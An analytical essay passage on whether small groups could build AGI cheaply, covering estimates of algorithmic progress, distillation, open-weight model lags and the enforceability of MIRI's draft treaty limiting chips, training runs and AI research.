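In a reply to Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that an inefficient version of any new method would come before the efficient one. A developer with a huge cluster could make the inefficient version work by using far more compute and combining it with language models. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He adds that the core of modern language models could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's models.

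Evidence from language models partly supports him. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise finds that many past improvements help more when developers use more compute. A small group might therefore see little benefit from an idea that a large developer could recognize as valuable.

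Byrnes doesn't think this pattern will carry over. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But in a July 2026 addition to his earlier essay, he attributes the long series of gains to language models' reliance on data and compute. He also expects researchers at universities and start-ups to try many more ideas on small clusters than anyone tries on the largest ones. If one of those ideas worked far better than existing methods, its inventors might develop it to human level with the hardware they had.

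Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team, using less compute than 32 H100s and working before any larger group has built powerful AI, will take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. This very specific scenario excludes a small team that takes six months, as well as thousands of groups copying a low-compute method after a large developer has used it. Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about the order of events. The large developer's head start would matter most if governments or companies used it to prepare.

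### What small models show

Language models already run on ordinary computers. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a forum post from January 2026, recommends two, which need about 4 and 16 gigabytes of memory. Their conversation often seems as intelligent as an average adult's. The post takes this as a sign that far too many computers could run AGI, and suggests that a safe limit on hardware might have to be as low as a home computer from about 1985.

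But Google and OpenAI trained the two models, and according to a correction at the end of the post, cheaper PCs cannot train such a model and better ones would probably need about a decade to train even a smaller one. The two models show that useful abilities can fit into a small machine after a large company has paid for the training, but not that a small group could produce those abilities from scratch or that AGI would fit into the same machine.

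Research on brain-like alternatives had produced nothing comparable when Byrnes wrote in 2025. He called the existing simulations of the cortex unimpressive toy models with no practical use. But he expects the field to look that way until shortly before it succeeds, so poor results are only weak evidence against his view. A small system that solved one kind of puzzle with little compute wouldn't support his view much either, since many simple programs beat people at narrow tasks. Greenblatt sees some evidence in the investment boom. His own view predicted massive spending on AI before superintelligence, while Byrnes's made almost no prediction about it, and Greenblatt thinks this should shift the odds about two to one in favour of a slower takeoff.

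### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found such a valuable method. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but mentioned wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, but he argued that this didn't mean a proof was impossible, or even that it had to be complicated.

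On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein's checks and several others found no errors.

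The proof supports the analogy's main point, that a solution can exist despite a long record of failure, and shows how quickly one can be found. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution. The proof came about three months later. A lack of visible progress towards brain-like AI is therefore weak evidence that it is decades away.

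The proof gives less support to the idea that the answer will be simple in hindsight. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. That is still long, but Lean requires details that mathematicians would normally leave out, and people have had only a few weeks to look for a shorter argument.

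The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's belief that language models will stall. He had written that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to make AI much better beyond that point. But Claude helped to prove something no human knew how to prove. An OpenAI model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes. Language models may still have a ceiling, but in mathematics it is not the limit of existing human knowledge.

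Byrnes can still reply that his test for AGI is different. Alpöge helped choose the direction of the proof, and a computer could check the result exactly. Someone building a company has to choose goals and learn for years from slow, unclear feedback. Success in mathematics should lower confidence that language models will never do that, though it doesn't prove they can. Even if they reach AGI, a method that needs much less compute could still exist, because Byrnes's estimate of what a brain-like AI needs does not depend on language models failing.

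Language models might themselves find a method that needs far less compute. Byrnes thought this unlikely in 2025, when he expected them to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a software library. The Riemann proof makes it more plausible that they could find one. If they could, limits on frontier models would also slow the search for AI that needs no data centre. A government that wanted such limits would have to impose them before the search succeeded.

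## How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Even if nobody finds a new kind of AI, the existing kind keeps getting cheaper to train. If the first AGI is a very large neural network that only a frontier developer can afford, two trends will lower the cost of training a second one. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, and algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach the same ability. How soon a small group could repeat the result depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

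### A worked example

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every *a* months and the price of compute halves every *h* months. A training run that first cost *K*₀ then costs, after *t* months,

*K* = *K*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*a* − *t*/*h*)

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, so *h* is 24. If *a* is 8, better methods halve the cost 7.5 times in five years and cheaper chips halve it another 2.5 times. Those ten halvings divide the cost by 1,024, so a $100 million run falls to about $98,000. If *a* is 24, the cost halves only five times and the run still costs about $3 million.

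The formula also gives the delay before a group with a fixed budget can afford a run. Grok 4's training cost about $500 million, so a group with $1 million would have to wait for the cost to halve nine times. That takes four and a half years at the faster rate and nine years at the slower one. Both estimates cover only the final run, and a group that also had to work out the method would pay for many experiments first.

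### From image recognition to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an influential early study from OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train image-recognition networks to the accuracy of AlexNet. That 2012 network put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test pictures. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to match that score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

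The measured gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed published results statistically, because retraining a decade of language models would have been far more expensive. They collected the size, amount of training text, date and prediction error of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the date, so that each parameter and each piece of text could count for more in a later model. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

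Extrapolating this rate gives the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues later examined. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in their data. They also warned that their work gave no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method.

The statistical model assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

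### Gains that appear only at large scale

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods save more compute the larger the training run, which is another reason for caution. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

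They extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, all the innovations they counted since 2012 together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scales the total gain was under 100-fold. For runs of 10^16 FLOP it might have been only 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law gives in a decade.

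The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes that a pattern holds across five more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI suspects that larger experiments might give a different answer.

If the pattern does hold, the largest figures are a poor guide to how quickly a follower could catch up. They come from comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM of the same ability, which would have been so large that nobody ever trained one. A group repeating the first AGI would start from the original developer's design, so its only savings in compute would come from discoveries made since then.

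The worked example can be compared with GPT-2, which people have trained twice. According to Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), training the largest version cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced it for $672, about 70 times less. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of ten, fewer operations for a factor of three, and better use of the chips for a factor of about two. Gundlach thinks some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Still, if a $100 million run became cheaper at the same pace, it would cost about $1.4 million after five years, much closer to the slow case in the worked example than to the fast one.

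Gundlach also used records from a competition in which entrants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. With those records included, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han found almost the same rate with a different method in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think better recipes mattered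 mainly because they made very large runs possible.

### Faster estimates from recent models

Studies of models released since 2023 find much faster progress. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far and draws a line through them. By this method, the compute needed to catch up with a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

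Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad multiple-choice exam. The compute used to train the smallest model that reached a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient over the period. Much of the rest came from companies' own techniques and from tuning individual models. One company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

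Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used. Better techniques had reduced the compute needed to match an older level of ability, but developers reached new levels mainly by using more compute.

By February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The next table applies some of these rates to the worked example, with hardware prices halving every two years throughout.

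| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $100 million run after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 24 months | 1.4-fold | $3.1 million |
| Small-scale experiments (Gundlach; Dwarkesh Podcast) | 1.6-fold | $1.7 million |
| Halving every 8 months (close to Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | $98,000 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | $180 |

The last row is a good reason not to extend the fastest estimates over many years. They rest on a few models from a short period, and a single inefficient model can distort them. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate lasted for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

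Even so, the compute needed to match a recent model has fallen quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In data that Epoch AI published in May, it scores slightly above Grok 4 on an index that combines many tests. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because it was more efficient. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and matched its score within the margin of error, with about an eleventh of the compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because neither developer published one. But if the estimates are roughly right, about 600 H100s could complete a run like Kimi K2.5's in six months. The chips would cost about $20 million, and the run would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

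### Learning from a stronger model

Part of the gap between the slow and fast estimates probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into the original. The small-scale experiments trained each model from scratch on ordinary web text, whereas commercial developers can train on the outputs of a better model.

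Distillation can't explain the whole gap, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found rapid progress. Developers have also become much better at choosing and producing training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A small group could not afford that, though it could use whatever others published.

The price of using a given ability has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it, with prices dropping between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes part of this to cheaper hardware, companies' pricing and distillation. A developer can also spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Falling prices therefore mean more people can use an ability, but they overstate how much easier it has become to create.

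A distilled model can approach its teacher's ability, but distillation alone does not take it further. If a ban stopped everyone from building AGI, a secret project would have no AGI to learn from and would have to make the remaining progress by itself. The slower estimates would then be a better guide to how long it needed. Once a company had built AGI and sold access to it, other groups could train on its answers, and the faster estimates would become more plausible. Restraint would therefore be easier to maintain before the first AGI than after it, though a company that had built one could still slow imitators by keeping it private or by closing the accounts of customers who seemed to be copying it.

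### More followers and stronger leaders

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and *f*ₐ turns those operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance, so an actor that already spends a lot can reach new abilities. In the paper's example, a large company is the first to train a model with some new ability, a smaller company does so later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has moved on to much more capable models. Its lead grows further if it also spends more, as frontier developers have done.

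If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the access effect is what matters. The argument for coordination pessimism relies on this assumption, since one of its premises is that a single builder of AGI is enough for catastrophe. A company with a far better system could make the thousandth builder harmless only by using that system to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think this might work in computer security, where a stronger model could find flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. If danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, as in a contest between armies, the performance effect matters more and small followers are less of a threat.

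Leaders can also lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that when performance on an application has a ceiling, further spending gains the leader little and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, are already almost perfect. A legal cap on training compute would have a similar effect, because the largest developers could not get further ahead by spending more on compute, while cheaper chips would let more and more groups reach the cap.

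*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two problems for a government that caps training compute. If a dangerous model comes to need less compute than the cap allows, the government has to lower the cap. As the requirement keeps falling, people can eventually train such a model on small clusters that nobody monitors. According to the paper, limits on compute will probably be unworkable by the time a single consumer GPU is enough. On that view, the limits will eventually stop working unless governments also restrict research into better methods.

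### What DeepSeek's published costs leave out

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a cheap model that nearly matches an earlier one. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a combined score of 94.1 on four tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million. This figure assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It covers the main training run and the shorter stages after it. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s for about two months, and that many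 chips would cost about $70 million at the H100's launch price.

The omitted costs matter less to a group that already knows exactly what to do. If it can rent the chips, it might pay close to the published figure, while a group that has to discover the method would also have to pay for failed attempts. DeepSeek described much of its method publicly, so later groups could skip some of that work.

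Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, and V3 scores higher on Epoch's capability index. V3 was released 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed halved about every eight months. This matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so V3's low figure does not require an extraordinary breakthrough.

### Models that anyone can download

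A group may not need to train a model, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are not far behind the models that companies keep to themselves. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for statistical error. The lag averaged four months, or six months without that allowance.

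The true gap may be larger, because some companies do not release their most capable models and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are secret.

Government testers have found similar lags. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks soon after its release in June 2026 and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months at hacking.

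Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

These lags measure how soon people can *run* a model with a given ability, not how soon they can train one. The companies that train the leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have large computing budgets, and a government can find them. If they stopped publishing their models, a small group would have to train its own. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If a company built AGI and the current lag held, a comparable model might be free to download within a year. Groups could then run AGI without access to a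 giant cluster, although the number of copies each could run would still depend on its chips.

This gives supporters of restraint an easier task than policing every computer owner. They would have to persuade or compel perhaps a dozen companies not to publish. Every one of those companies would have to comply, because one release is enough to supply everyone.

### Whether AI agents can replace a research staff

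A group that lacks the skill to train a model gains little from cheap training. Hanson thought a small team could not match the accumulated work of an industry. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, might change that by giving a few people the output of a large staff.

The evidence so far suggests that AI is helping more with technical work, but how much it helps is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed code that represented very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase suggests that AI was helping people write code, but doesn't show that it could replace them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes many reports of AI improving solutions to difficult technical problems, including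 some in AI research. But it finds these contributions hard to compare with human effort, and people are more likely to report successes than failures.

Agents might also run short of compute for testing ideas. The usual economic model multiplies the quality of an AI's algorithms by its training compute to get its capability, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even brilliant agents would achieve little more until they got more chips. Small experiments can also mislead. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other ideas may look bad at small scale but good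 at large scale.

Better training data is a more promising target for a small automated team. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different selections of text and measuring the results. Patel and Han ran experiments like this using at most 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a few hours. If such gains carry over to larger models, agents could reduce the compute needed for a given ability without using a large cluster.

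A small group could rent the agents from a frontier developer, which might notice the work and close the account, or run open-weight ones on its own hardware. One copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips, which would cost about $1 million at the H100's launch price. A single copy can work on many tasks at once, so if agents become able to do the research unaided, it might do the work of many paid researchers. The group would then find expertise easier to get than the compute for a frontier training run.

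## Whether limits on chips and training could be enforced

If compute is the ingredient a small group finds hardest to get, governments could try to limit who builds AGI by controlling compute. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by staff at MIRI with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky had doubted in 2008 that rules on supercomputers could prevent AI.

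The draft treaty targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits below the amount used for the largest models of 2025. These limits would also cover any AGI that needs a large training run. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council, and a technical body would run it from day to day.

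### What the draft treaty would limit

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may do it without a report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The country must report it in advance, with all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing; developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

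The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a twentieth of GPT-4's. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either leading country could veto any exception.

Owners would have to move any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Owners could keep their chips and still use them remotely to run existing models. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

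Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the declared facilities, they could use cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A country that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, including in countries that had never joined. The treaty leaves penalties for individual researchers to each government, but requires them to be severe enough to deter. The commentary mentions a possible model for severe cases, the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

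### How long sixteen chips would take

The largest cluster that could escape monitoring has 16 H100s. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, meaning the chips do half the work they could in theory. They call this realistic but optimistic.

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

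10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

Training would take two years, or three if the chips ran at a third of their top speed, or four if they used 16-bit numbers at 50% of top speed. A group could wait that long, but its model would be out of date by 2025 standards.

The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to train a model that matches one trained with 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods, and how much less time they would need with better methods. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of that size, counting from the start of the treaty.

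| H100s | 2025 methods | Ten times more efficient | A hundred times more efficient | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 days | 1.2 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | Never |

With methods a hundred times more efficient, the run would need 10^22 FLOP. The treaty requires almost no reporting of runs that small, so even a perfect register of the world's chips would not help enforcement. A group that used these methods and kept its sixteen chips running for the full two years could match a run of 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods, which is nearly five times GPT-4's training compute.

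Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in about four. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the same reductions would take one and two years, respectively.

The treaty's compute ceiling may already be too high for its original purpose. Kimi K2.5, which matched GPT-5 in January 2026, took about six times as much compute as the treaty would allow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 would fit under the ceiling by about September 2027. If it falls by a factor of ten, developers could have trained one within the limit in October 2026.

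The limit on further training looks weaker still. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can recall the ones that people have downloaded. The treaty therefore bans anyone from training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, even if training methods did not improve.

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, and its director could do so at once for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. But smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose a limit of sixteen chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce. Even if the limits stay where they are, a cluster of just under 100 chips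 could, by their timetable, reach the training limit in about four months, while authorities might take two years to find it.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

For these reasons, the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would limit research as well as chips. It would restrict research that significantly increases the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the compute it needs. It would also restrict research on ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, forms of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

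Scher and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's old point that knowledge can undo a limit on hardware. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, then after two and a half years one H100 could do what sixteen can do now. They conclude that no "non-draconian" system of checks would last more than a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single discovery could shorten that time without warning. They say the transformer cut the compute needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

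They also concede that the treaty would fail if a form of AI that needs far less compute succeeded. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in 15 days. The chip limits would not stop such a system, so preventing it would depend entirely on the research rules.

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods. The later wording includes "significantly" and "dramatically", so it would interfere with less research but might also allow many small savings in compute. Ten discoveries that each cut the compute needed by a fifth would together cut it ninefold, though none would be dramatic on its own. The commentary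 on the later version still says that the ban must cover all research that makes training more efficient, which is somewhat broader than the article's wording.

### How many people a research ban would have to cover

Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance because "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills for this research. They counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and reports for six leading models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They suspect only hundreds of these people are critical. In a 2025 interview, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large budget.

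Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. A government could interview 5,000 people and keep track of where they worked, but doing that for ten million would require mass surveillance.

The smaller count is right for research that needs a frontier developer's equipment, but much less suitable for research that needs only a few chips, because many more people have access to those. Scher and colleagues admit that a project to develop another form of AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Byrnes worries about these people, many of whom have never worked at a frontier company. A ban would therefore be easier to check for research that chip limits already help control than for research they fail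 to stop.

If better methods come from thousands of small improvements, a research ban that stopped nine-tenths of the work would slow progress a great deal and could give the treaty many extra years. But if a single team could find a method that needed far less compute, the tenth of the work that continued might be enough to find it, and the ban would work only if everyone complied.

In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said the small number of human researchers was reassuring only as long as people, not AIs, did most of the research. If AIs did most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using an existing model to improve AI, which he called a much harder problem. METR's 2026 account of AI contributions to difficult technical work suggests that inspectors may face this problem soon.

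### Objections to policing research

Scher said a ban on AI research, which people usually call impossible or crazy, is "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some research. International conventions ban work on biological and chemical weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 2014 the United States stopped funding experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous. The microbiologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had paused their work voluntarily.

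These examples show that governments and scientists can restrict research, but they are weaker evidence that a ban would hold when a builder needs only knowledge. Scarce plutonium and enriched uranium backed up nuclear secrecy, because a leaked design was not enough to build a bomb. The AI research ban would matter most if the necessary hardware were already common. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because the same laboratory equipment can be used for medicine and for weapons. The convention still has no permanent system of international inspection.

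Scher also cited American controls on cryptography, which treated encryption methods as weapons until 1996. That precedent is discouraging because strong encryption spread anyway. He acknowledged that American law on such controls was unclear. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

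Another objection is that nobody can define the banned research. In an online discussion of the draft treaty, one reader wanted a category that would capture nearly all AGI research without stopping much else. One test the reader suggested would ban any system that still worked well when copied into an unrelated field. The reader also feared that a committee under pressure to allow more research would draw the boundary badly. One of the treaty's drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

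Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limited only one would let progress continue through the other. They say they are not excited about restricting research and hope to keep the harm outside AI negligible. They argue that a ban on funding and publication would achieve a lot even without perfect policing, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments could also offer researchers other work. From 1994, an international centre helped Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to countries seeking bombs.

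Scher was least confident about checking whether another government was secretly breaking the ban, which he called "one of our big question marks". The proposal was to combine interviews, auditors, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and he described this as trying many methods and hoping they work.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has been trying to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, when it began to require licences for exporting them there. In November 2023 it widened the rules to close loopholes, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries.

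Nobody can measure exactly how much the controls slowed Chinese AI, because we can't observe how it would have developed without them. Chinese developers have less compute, but their best open-weight models trail the leaders by only months. Scher and colleagues estimated that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is consistent with controls that limit the size of a rival's largest projects but do much less to stop it from reaching a given ability a little later.

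Smugglers have moved chips on a very large scale. The MIRI draft roughly estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's estimate. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That much power would run about 1.2 million H100s in ordinary servers, not counting the power needed for cooling.

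Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. American officials began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into diverted chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. In November 2026, members of Congress were still asking whether officials had mishandled the investigation. The MIRI treaty would require governments to detect a much smaller number of chips, in a cluster of seventeen.

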